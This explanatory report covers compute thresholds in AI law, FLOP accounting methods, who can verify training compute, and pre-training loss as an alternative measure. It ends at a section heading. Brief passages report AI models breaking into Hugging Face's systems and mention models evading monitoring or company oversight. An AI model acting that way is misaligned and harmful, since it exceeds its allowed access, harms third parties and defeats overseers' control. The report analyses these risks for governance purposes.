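# Verifying AI training compute from outside, and the value of measuring it early

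## Training compute and the rules that use it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence model. Since 2023, governments in Europe and the United States have written this number into law. When it exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold, the company that trained the model (the developer) takes on extra duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or publishing how it manages the risks. Advocates of these thresholds claim that people outside the company can check the figure, and that the company can work it out before the model exists, early enough for a regulator to act. Whether these claims hold depends a good deal on who does the checking and what evidence they can get.

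### Counting the work of training

A model of the kind these laws address is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a pattern called the architecture. At the start of training, the parameters produce nonsense. The computer has the model predict each next word in a passage of text, compares the predictions with the real words, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers call this long, general stage pre-training. Post-training then makes the model useful. The developer trains it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning), or lets it attempt tasks and strengthens whatever led to good scores (reinforcement learning).

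Pre-training and fine-tuning both use compute, and writers disagree over whether to include both in the total. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended counting only pre-training. They wrote that fine-tuning at the time usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and that developers repeat it so often that re-measuring each version would be a heavy burden. Legislators have mostly chosen to count both.

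Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that the chip stores in a kind of scientific notation. A FLOP count measures total work, like the distance a car has travelled, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. People often confuse the two. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an otherwise careful comparison of AI laws from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the FLOPs in the legal thresholds as operations "per second". The difference matters because a rule about speed would apply to owning hardware, regardless of how the owner used it. The first American order to set compute thresholds included both types, one for training runs and one for the capacity of computing clusters.

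Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, can complete about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that speed, reaching the European threshold of 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 A100s one week, and the American threshold of 10^26 would take ten times as many. The later H100 reaches roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the same numerical precision. No real training run keeps its chips at top speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. The share of top speed that goes into useful training operations is called utilisation. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. Reaching 10^26 would take 100,000 H100s the same time, or 10,000 more than nine months.

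The cost of a training run is harder to pin down. Heim and Koessler put the chip time at $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, using a 2024 rental price of $1.80 per H100-hour that they called rather optimistic. Their totals also imply a utilisation of around 70 percent, which is high. At 40 percent, a 10^25 run takes about seven million chip-hours, so at $2 an hour it would cost about $14 million, and a 10^26 run about $140 million. These costs fall as chips improve, and Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of operations per dollar every 2.1 years. The estimates also cover only the final run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about a fifth of 10^26 operations, yet the company's chief executive put the cost of developing it at "much more" than $100 million.

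### What a threshold does

A compute threshold separates models that deserve a closer look from those that probably do not. The reasoning is that more training compute goes with lower error in a model's predictions (a regularity researchers call a scaling law), lower error tends to go with greater ability at real tasks, and greater ability tends to go with greater potential for harm. Each of these relationships is loose, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute is therefore a very crude proxy for risk. Some dangerous tools fall far below any threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-design program that found tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours when its users set it to search for them.

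Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to serve as an "initial filter". When a model crosses the compute threshold, the regulator should be alerted and the developer should have to test the model. The test results should then determine most of the safeguards. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires an online platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks it creates for society, even though reaching that number doesn't in itself make a platform dangerous.

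Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in DATUREX's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, a model is "presumed to have high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it finds by other means that the model has equivalent capabilities.

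| Law | Threshold (operations) | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Signed October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Adopted June 2024 | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Enacted September 2025 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Final version signed March 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 |
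| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | Signed July 2026 | Phased in from January 2027 |

Two of these texts changed during 2026. New York repealed its first version before it took effect and enacted a replacement close to California's, without an earlier draft's requirement that training cost at least $100 million. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July to simplify its implementation. Experts and EU governments had also wanted a new compute threshold, but the Commission had not committed to one as of April, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

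The three state definitions match almost word for word. *California SB 53* (2025, archived by AGORA), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all set the threshold at more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't get under it by switching number formats. All three count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, along with the original run. In all three, the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, which is much easier to audit than a FLOP count.

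### The properties claimed for compute

Heim and Koessler credit training compute with six useful properties:

- It tracks risk, by way of the three links above.
- It is easy and cheap to measure.
- It is hard to circumvent, because a developer that cuts compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model.
- The developer can estimate it before training and calculate it before release.
- Outside parties can verify it.
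- It tracks cost, so a well-placed line leaves small firms and universities alone.

The list in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* is nearly the same, but gives more weight to the fact that nobody can train a model without compute. The article also lists the lack of an industry standard for measuring compute as a limitation. Heim and Koessler note the same gap but are less worried about it, because the compute used in large runs was growing about fourfold a year, so an error of a factor of two equals six months of growth. That is reassuring about the general trend, but it doesn't help a regulator assess a particular model just under the threshold.

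Early measurability and external verifiability matter more to the case for compute than their place on the list suggests. Both works concede that tests of what a model can do are closer to the risk than compute is, so the case for using compute as the trigger rests largely on the weaknesses of those tests. A developer can run them reliably only once it has a model to test, and two competent evaluators may reach different results. California's statute includes both properties. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and it must aim for definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

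Compute can be estimated early and verified from outside, but perhaps not at the same time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes compute as something a developer can estimate before training and an outsider can verify after it. Before the run, an outsider can inspect only the plan. The records that could confirm the estimate accumulate during training, so a regulator who acts on the estimate before then is relying on the developer's word.

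### Who does the checking

A verifier is any outside party that checks a compute figure. The developer knows the architecture, the data, the chips and the logs. Verifiers have only part of this information, and how much they have varies widely.

The main verifier Heim and Koessler have in mind is the compute provider, the company that owns or rents out the chips. It bills by the chip-hour, so it already knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and it can report that without seeing the customer's data or model design. But its invoices don't distinguish chip-hours spent on training from those spent answering users' questions. And a developer that trains in its own data centres is its own compute provider, so there is no outside provider to report its usage. The laws now in force or about to take effect put no reporting duty on compute providers. California's earlier bill, SB 1047,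 which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required them to know their customers.

Regulators start with what the developer files and anything else they can demand. The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An American state office starts with much less. California requires a transparency report with each new frontier model, which must give its release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but need not include training compute. New York will add a disclosure statement covering the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. An official could read both and learn that the company considers itself covered, but not how much compute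 it used for training.

Auditors see more, but only at the developers that hire them. From January 2028, Illinois will require each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The audit covers compliance with the safety framework and the related publishing duties. In practice, only companies that accept they are over the threshold will hire an auditor, so a developer that wrongly places itself below the threshold may never be audited.

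Heim and Koessler mention commitments between states as one possible use of compute verification. This is also the setting where verification is hardest. A government checking whether a rival keeps to an agreement may know little more than independent researchers, who work from what companies publish and what can be inferred from it. It also has more reason than anyone else to suspect that the records it receives are forged.

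### Three questions inside one word

To "verify" training compute can mean answering any of three questions, and evidence that settles one of them may leave the others untouched.

If a developer reports that a training run used 3 × 10^26 operations, a verifier needs the developer's own records of the run, and some reason to believe them, to confirm that exact figure.

It can be much easier to tell whether a model is above or below a threshold of 10^26 operations than to find its exact training compute. If a researcher estimates 5 × 10^26 and could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the model is still over the threshold. An estimate of 1.2 × 10^26 with the same margin would leave the question open. Rental records can show that a model is below the threshold. Three million H100-hours yield about 10^25 operations at the top speed given earlier, so a customer that used no other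 chips cannot have reached 10^26. Even a perfect count may not settle whether a model is over the threshold, because a developer and a regulator can agree on every operation performed and still disagree about which ones the law includes.

Checking a declared training run cannot reveal whether the developer left another run undeclared. Suppose a developer declares a run of 8 × 10^25 operations in a rented data centre, then continues training the same model elsewhere for another 5 × 10^25. Its records of the declared run are genuine and the figure for that run is correct, but the model's total of 1.3 × 10^26 operations is over the threshold. To rule this out, a verifier has to find out which chips the developer could use and what each was used for during that period.

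## Why regulators want a measure available before the model exists

Nobody can fully count or verify a model's training compute until training ends. Supporters of compute thresholds want a figure sooner and accept a rougher one to get it. They reason that a model can do some harm before its release, that precautions take time to prepare, and that a developer will have them ready only if it knows early that the law requires them. The regulator also needs to know early, or it will have little left to influence. Planned training compute is one of the few figures available at that stage.

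### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report, as described in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), the model with the broadest confirmed role in the break-in was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. A law whose duties began at release would not have applied to that model.

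Developers can keep a working model in-house for months. Anthropic's December 2026 chart of its models' progress included internal models from August, September and November. The company had released none of them, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Companies use AI heavily in their own research, so AI systems could come to build their successors with little human involvement. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". That process could go a long way before any customer saw the result.

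A model can be stolen even before training ends, because developers save intermediate copies of the parameters during the run, and a late copy may be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. Heim and Koessler therefore use cybersecurity as their example of a precaution that should begin with the run. A developer that knows a run will be large can secure the data centre before any valuable copies exist.

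The break-in supports a later deadline than the risk of theft does. The models that got into Hugging Face already worked, so a warning at the end of pre-training might have left enough time to test and contain them. The main reasons for a trigger before training starts are to protect the model from theft and to give testers the time they need.

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, audits and red-teaming, in which experts try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, are expensive and time-consuming. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion article written soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, proposes a procedure that depends on advance warning. The regulator sets the threshold above the compute of the current generation of models and below what it expects of the next. Developers then test every model that crosses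 it for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and if they find none, the regulator raises the threshold. Transformer argues that testing every new model instead would mean thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no such risk, at a cost many start-ups couldn't afford.

### One model from plan to release

A hypothetical example shows when each possible trigger becomes available. A developer reserves 100,000 chips three months before training starts. Each chip can perform up to 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40 percent utilisation. Pre-training uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and takes about 35 days. Post-training then runs for 60 days on roughly a seventh of the chips and adds another 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Staff begin using an early version of the model as soon as pre-training ends. The company tests the finished model for a month and releases it 125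 days after training began.

| Possible trigger | When a usable figure exists | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Planned compute | When the developer settles the model's size, data and chips | −90 |
| Planned spending | At the same time, though the bills come later | −90 |
| Pre-training loss (prediction error) | Partial readings during pre-training, the final one at its end | 35 |
| Capability tests | Early results on intermediate copies, better ones after post-training | 95 |
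| Number of users | After release | 125 onward |
| Incidents | After something has gone wrong | Any day once a working model exists |

Planned compute is available before training because developers need the figure themselves. As Heim and Koessler point out, a leading run ties up tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars, so the company has a strong incentive to calculate the total compute before committing to the run. The calculation needs only the architecture and the amount of training data.

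Planned spending is also available before the model exists, since it is nearly the same figure as planned compute multiplied by a price. The amended SB 1047 would have covered a model above 10^26 operations only if the compute cost more than $100 million at the start of training. At $2 per chip-hour, the invented model's compute costs about $208 million. If the price fell to 90 cents, the cost would drop to $94 million and the bill would not cover the model, even though its abilities would be the same.

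Those abilities are much harder to know in advance. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its smaller versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, but scores jumped once training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the scoring, because a test that accepts only exact answers hides gradual improvement. Even if that explains the jump, regulators often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a model can complete a cyberattack. Heim and Koessler report that capability forecasters disagree so much that their forecasts are probably very unreliable.

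Testing the raw model on day 35 only partly solves the problem, because the test may badly understate how capable the model will be when staff are using it by day 95. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

The number of users is known too late to help prevent most of the harms above. The EU AI Act includes it among the criteria the Commission may consider, and presumes a high impact on the market when a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. In the example, that count is zero for the 90 days when staff are already using the model. Incidents are the most direct evidence of danger, but that evidence arrives after the harm has happened. California's SB 53, in the copy archived by AGORA, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it,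 or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Compute is one of several measures available on day −90. Heim and Koessler compare eleven possible measures and mark five as available before development: architecture and training algorithm, number of parameters, training data, training compute, and risk estimates. They prefer compute because it is easier to measure than data quality or risk, and tracks risk better than the number of parameters. They call this ranking a first pass, and it rests more on their judgement than on measurement.

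### A clock that starts too late

A large cluster of chips can do a lot of computation in the days or weeks that legal deadlines allow. The hardware-based estimate of that computation is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, utilisation and running time. The 100,000 chips in the example complete 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 a day. They pass 10^25 operations after about 2.9 days and 10^26 after about 29 days.

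Suppose a law gave the developer two weeks to notify the regulator after a training run crossed a compute threshold. With a threshold of 10^25 operations, the notification would be due on day 17. By then the chips would have completed 5.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly six times the threshold, and any run that needed fewer would already be over. With a threshold of 10^26, the notification would be due on day 43, eight days after pre-training ended and the staff began using the model.

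The delay matters more for larger clusters. A cluster of 500,000 chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in about 14 hours and could reach 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP before the two weeks ended.

If the two weeks ran from the plan instead, the notification would be due on day −76, almost eleven weeks before the first operation. The starting event matters far more than the length of the deadline, since starting at the plan would gain three months and shortening the deadline to one week would gain only seven days.

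### How the laws handle plans

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The reason, according to Recital 112 in the Act's explanatory preamble, is that training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", so the developer can know before training is complete whether the model will meet the threshold.

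"Before the training is complete" is a weaker standard than "before it begins", because a developer that first did the calculation halfway through its run would still fit the recital's description. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines largely address this by expecting developers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts. The estimate also helps establish when a company "knows" it will cross the threshold. A developer with two plans, one above the threshold and one below, could honestly say it hadn't decided, but that would be harder to maintain once it had to produce an estimate at a fixed point.

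A developer can also argue, under the same article, that its model poses no systemic risk even though it crosses the threshold. Heim and Koessler approve of this because they think developers should be free to drop early precautions that prove unnecessary. This option makes an early trigger easier to justify, because a false alarm leads to some paperwork and security spending, and the developer can then ask to be exempted.

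California's SB 53 is also partly forward-looking. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or "initiated the training" of, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. The company in the example therefore becomes a frontier developer on day 0, four weeks before its model passes 10^26 operations. It is not covered on day −90, when it has planned the training but not started it. However, the definition of a frontier model uses the past tense, covering a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so duties tied to the model itself may not apply during the first 29 days.

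The company also does not have to tell the state that it has started, because SB 53 has no equivalent of the European notification. If its revenue is above the law's limit, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. The public transparency report is due only when the company makes the model available to others, which is day 125 in the example.

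The revoked American order set the reporting duty earlier, requiring companies to tell the federal government about "ongoing or planned activities" to develop models above its threshold, along with their security measures and red-teaming results. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to implement this in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order. A more recent federal step, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, relies on voluntary commitments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it on 29 September 2026.

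The laws also differ on models that a developer never releases. California's law clearly covers them, since a large developer's safety framework must address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The American order applied to development itself, whether or not the model was released. Europe's position is less certain because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and a purely internal model has no customers. Andrš argues that such models may still fall under the Act and that companies cannot assume they are out of scope. Europe has the clearest duty to give early notice, but until a regulator or court settles the point, it is unclear whether that duty covers internal models, for which early notice matters most.

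### When the plan changes

An early trigger is reliable only if the developer's plan is accurate. Heim and Koessler's figure of about 1 percent for fine-tuning dates from 2024, when the most they had seen, apart from one small robotics model, was about 14 percent. Post-training has since become far more important. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog commentary on figures OpenAI published in November, notes that the company's pre-training results barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, came from post-training and the move to models that reason at length before answering. The figures don't show how many operations the post-training took, but they help explain why a developer might do more of it than planned.

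A developer might plan 8 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and expect post-training to add a tenth as much, for a total of 8.8 × 10^25, below the American threshold of 10^26. If reinforcement learning goes well and the team extends it until it equals 30 percent of pre-training, the total becomes 1.04 × 10^26. The developer's first estimate was honest, but the model crosses the threshold late in post-training, when staff may have been using it for weeks. Leading developers do train models below this threshold. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, many of them far less.

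A developer may also train an old model further, and no estimate made before the original run could have included that compute. California counts later "material modifications" toward the total, so a model released at 9 × 10^25 operations could cross the threshold a year later with another 2 × 10^25 of pre-training on new data.

Some of these errors shrink during training, because operations already done no longer need to be forecast. If a plan for 8 × 10^25 operations could be wrong by 30 percent either way, the final total could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^26, and a regulator cannot rule out that it will cross the threshold. Once the developer has logged 6 × 10^25 operations, only the remaining 2 × 10^25 is uncertain, and the range narrows to between 7.4 × 10^25 and 8.6 × 10^25, below the threshold. A regulator could therefore ask for a new estimate when pre-training ends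 and another before any large addition. European law already does something similar, since a decision to extend training past the threshold starts a new two-week reporting period. In California, the same decision would change what the developer "intends to use", but the developer would not have to report it.

Heim and Koessler's objection to re-measuring every fine-tuned version is persuasive for small changes. A model at 9 × 10^25 operations would need a thousand fine-tuning jobs of 10^22 each to reach the 10^26 threshold, so nobody needs to redo the estimate after each one. The objection is much less persuasive when a developer plans a single addition large enough to reach the threshold, because it will already have budgeted for the chips.

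A more serious weakness of updating is that the corrected number can arrive too late. In the case of the extended reinforcement learning, even a prompt update would reach the regulator after the company had started using the model internally. A margin would help. For instance, the law could require companies to notify the regulator of any run planned at more than half the threshold, and keep the heavier duties for models that actually cross it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that lower thresholds mean more work for regulators as well as companies, but a short notice takes both sides much less work than a full evaluation.

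### Pre-training loss as an alternative

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed tracking the result of pre-training instead of the work that goes into it. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. As Kaplan summarises it, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models' behaviour.

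Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability p to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 40 percent would have a loss of about 0.92 and a perplexity of 2.5, as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely words each time.

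Measuring a model's loss captures improvements that a FLOP count misses, because a developer that finds a better training method can reach a lower loss with the same number of operations. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis from the research organisation METR, estimates that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A regulator who watched only compute would miss whatever part of this acceleration came from better methods.

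A model's loss is known later than its planned compute. Heim and Koessler list loss as available before release but not before development. Developers set the compute budget themselves, but before training they can only predict loss, by applying scaling laws to smaller runs. In the example, the final loss reading comes on day 35, more than four months after the developer settled its compute plan.

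Kaplan responded in December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and setting out three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most serious is that loss covers only pre-training, so it misses gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Loss can also rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, clearly better than o3's 0.902, but its capability score was 137, twelve points lower, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post.

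The remaining drawbacks concern how companies would respond to a limit. A developer can shift its loss by changing its training setup or the format of the evaluation text. It would also have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. According to Lorica, Anthropic also points out that a company held back by a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

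These incentives would be strong under the limits Pachocki proposed, because crossing one would mean stopping work. They would be weaker if crossing a given loss only required a developer to notify a regulator. In either case, loss has the problem that it doesn't register reinforcement learning. Compute is a better measure in this respect, since European and Californian law both count the operations used in reinforcement learning, but the count doesn't measure how much ability those operations added.

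Outsiders would also find loss harder to check than compute. Heim and Koessler rate the external verifiability of loss as medium and that of compute as high. To confirm a loss figure, a verifier would need access to the model before post-training, as well as text that the developer had not trained it on. Comparing companies would be harder still because each measures loss with its own code, so according to oaoage only the slopes of their curves are comparable. OpenAI took its test text from its own codebase, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the company admits the sample is small.

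Kaplan proposes combining several measures instead of using a single limit, and sharing the data with OpenAI and others. According to oaoage, the measures cover a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. All of these relate more directly to the danger than a FLOP count does, but a developer can measure them only once it has a working model.

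## How the operations in a training run are counted

A verifier can check a developer's FLOP figure only if both count operations the same way. Developers use two standard formulas. The architecture-based estimate starts from the model's size and the amount of training data, and the hardware-based estimate starts from the chips and how long they ran. For most models, the two estimates differ by no more than about a factor of two. Disagreements over which operations to count can change the total by far more, and the law settles only some of them.

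### Counting from the model's design

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. To process one token, the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, so a model with P parameters needs about 2P operations to read a token and predict the next one, a step called the forward pass.

In training, a backward pass follows, in which the chip works out how to adjust the parameters. It goes back through the model layer by layer and makes two calculations for each parameter. One finds how the error would change if the parameter changed. The other finds how the error would change if the incoming number changed, which the chip has to know before it can move on to the previous layer. Each calculation again takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass costs about 4P operations.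 Together the passes cost 6P per token, and for D tokens of training text the total is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The formula leaves out some smaller groups of operations. The main one is attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the passage, where the number of operations also depends on the passage's length. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) checked the formula against a detailed calculation for one large model and found a difference of only about 6 percent. They warn that training mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more would need the detailed calculation.

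Many models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides most of the parameters into groups, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The other parameters aren't used in computing that token, so P should be the number of parameters active for each token. A model with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, that trains on 15 trillion tokens uses 3.6 × 10^24 operations, well under the European threshold. Putting all 400 billion into the formula would give 3.6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model well over the threshold.

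A similar correction applies when a developer freezes part of a model, for example to add image recognition to a finished language model. The chip still uses each frozen parameter in the forward pass and to pass the error back, but it skips the calculation that would adjust the parameter, so each one requires four operations per token instead of six.

### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they ran in seconds (L), each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second (H) and the utilisation (U):

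C = N × L × H × U

If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. The method works for any kind of training because it doesn't require knowing what the chips were calculating. For the same reason, it can't distinguish training from another job on the same chips.

Utilisation is the hardest of the four inputs to determine. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20 to 60 percent for language models, so a guess could be wrong by a factor of three. The term also has two meanings. The formula uses the share of the chip's peak arithmetic speed that the run achieves, but common monitoring tools use "GPU utilisation" for the share of time in which the chip was doing anything, which is usually much higher.

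*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on further training of existing language models, may have mixed up these meanings. It applies the Commission's version of the formula with a utilisation of 85 percent for its largest stage, which gives 2.5 × 10^23 operations. If the chips actually ran at 40 percent of peak speed, the stage took 1.2 × 10^23 operations.

### Llama 3.1 405B, worked both ways

Developers rarely publish enough to try both formulas on a large model. Meta did so for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's Llama Team (2024) gives the model's size as 405 billion parameters, all of them active for every token, and its pre-training data as 15.6 trillion tokens. The architecture-based estimate is therefore

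6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

which is also the figure that the Llama Team reports.

For the hardware-based estimate, Meta's model card gives 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. The H100's peak speed in the 16-bit number format that Meta used is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The Llama Team reports a utilisation of 38 to 43 percent, depending on the stage of training. At the two ends of that range,

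1.11 × 10^11 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.38 ≈ 4.2 × 10^25

1.11 × 10^11 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.43 ≈ 4.7 × 10^25

The chips therefore seem to have performed 10 to 25 percent more operations than the model's design required. Attention explains part of the gap. Erben and colleagues did the detailed calculation for this model, which raised the architecture-based estimate to 4.06 × 10^25 operations.

Lost time probably explains most of the rest. The Llama Team counted 466 interruptions over 54 days, mostly from faulty hardware, and reported that more than 90 percent of the time went into useful training. The model card doesn't specify whether its "total GPU time required for training" includes the stoppages. If it does, and a tenth of the time was lost, a utilisation of 41 percent gives 4.05 × 10^25 operations, almost exactly the detailed figure. The match is partly luck, since less time may have been lost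 and the utilisation varied. The card's hours may also cover post-training, but Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning added only about 1 percent.

None of this affects the model's legal position, because all of these estimates are between 10^25 and 10^26. For a model 2.3 times as large, the simple architecture-based estimate would be 8.7 × 10^25 and the hardware-based estimate could be as high as 1.08 × 10^26, so the American threshold of 10^26 would fall between them.

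The two estimates agree fairly well for Llama. For 23 models with enough published information, Erben and colleagues found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with wide variation. They recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. A model with estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25 would then count as 1.006 × 10^25, just over the European threshold. The Commission didn't adopt this proposal. It lets developers choose their method, so a company with one estimate on each side of the threshold has a reason to use the lower one.

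### Which operations belong in the total

SB 53 has one sentence on how to count operations. In AGORA's copy, that sentence adds the operations used in later training to those of the original run, but the statute has no rule for synthetic data, failed runs or repeated operations.

The European Commission (2025) gives much more detail in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", and the annex lists examples of what to include and leave out.

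Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want a broader count that includes all the compute a project used, except compute that went into existing open resources or into work done only to reduce risks to society. They are partly responding to the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers. The Forum's recommendations leave out abandoned versions of a model and operations repeated to save memory, and Casper and colleagues argue that such exclusions create loopholes.

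| Does this count toward the total? | EU guidelines | SB 53 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed and exploratory runs | No | No explicit rule | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples | No explicit rule | Yes |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | No explicit rule | No, if it already existed |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, but not the training of grading models | Yes | Yes |
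| Training a teacher model | No | No explicit rule | Yes, unless it was already open |
| All parts of a merged model | Yes | No explicit rule | Yes, unless they were already open |
| Later fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low-precision operations | Yes, same as any other | Yes, integer or floating-point | No separate rule |
| Operations repeated to save memory | No | No explicit rule | Yes |

The exception for safety work can be hard to apply. The Commission exempts evaluations and red-teaming, which is straightforward because they don't change the model. Casper and colleagues want a wider exemption so that the count doesn't discourage developers from reducing risks. But Erben and colleagues warn against exempting safety training, because it often also improves a model's abilities, and nobody can cleanly divide the operations between the two purposes.

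### Failed runs and experiments

The Commission's count leaves out experiments that contributed only what the staff learned from them. Leaving out small experiments hardly changes the total. The Llama Team planned its model with test runs of between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations each. A hundred runs at the top of that range would have added 10^24 operations, less than 3 percent of the final run.

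A failed run at full size is different. Suppose a developer finds a design flaw after 6 × 10^25 operations, abandons the model and trains a new one from scratch with 7 × 10^25. The Commission's total is 7 × 10^25, but Casper and colleagues would count 1.3 × 10^26. If the purpose is to predict what the new model can do, the Commission has the better argument, since the new model contains none of the abandoned parameters. But excluding the failed run makes verification harder, because a regulator who sees enough chip-hours for 1.3 × 10^26 operations has to be satisfied that nearly half of those operations went into the abandoned model.

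### Training on the output of other models

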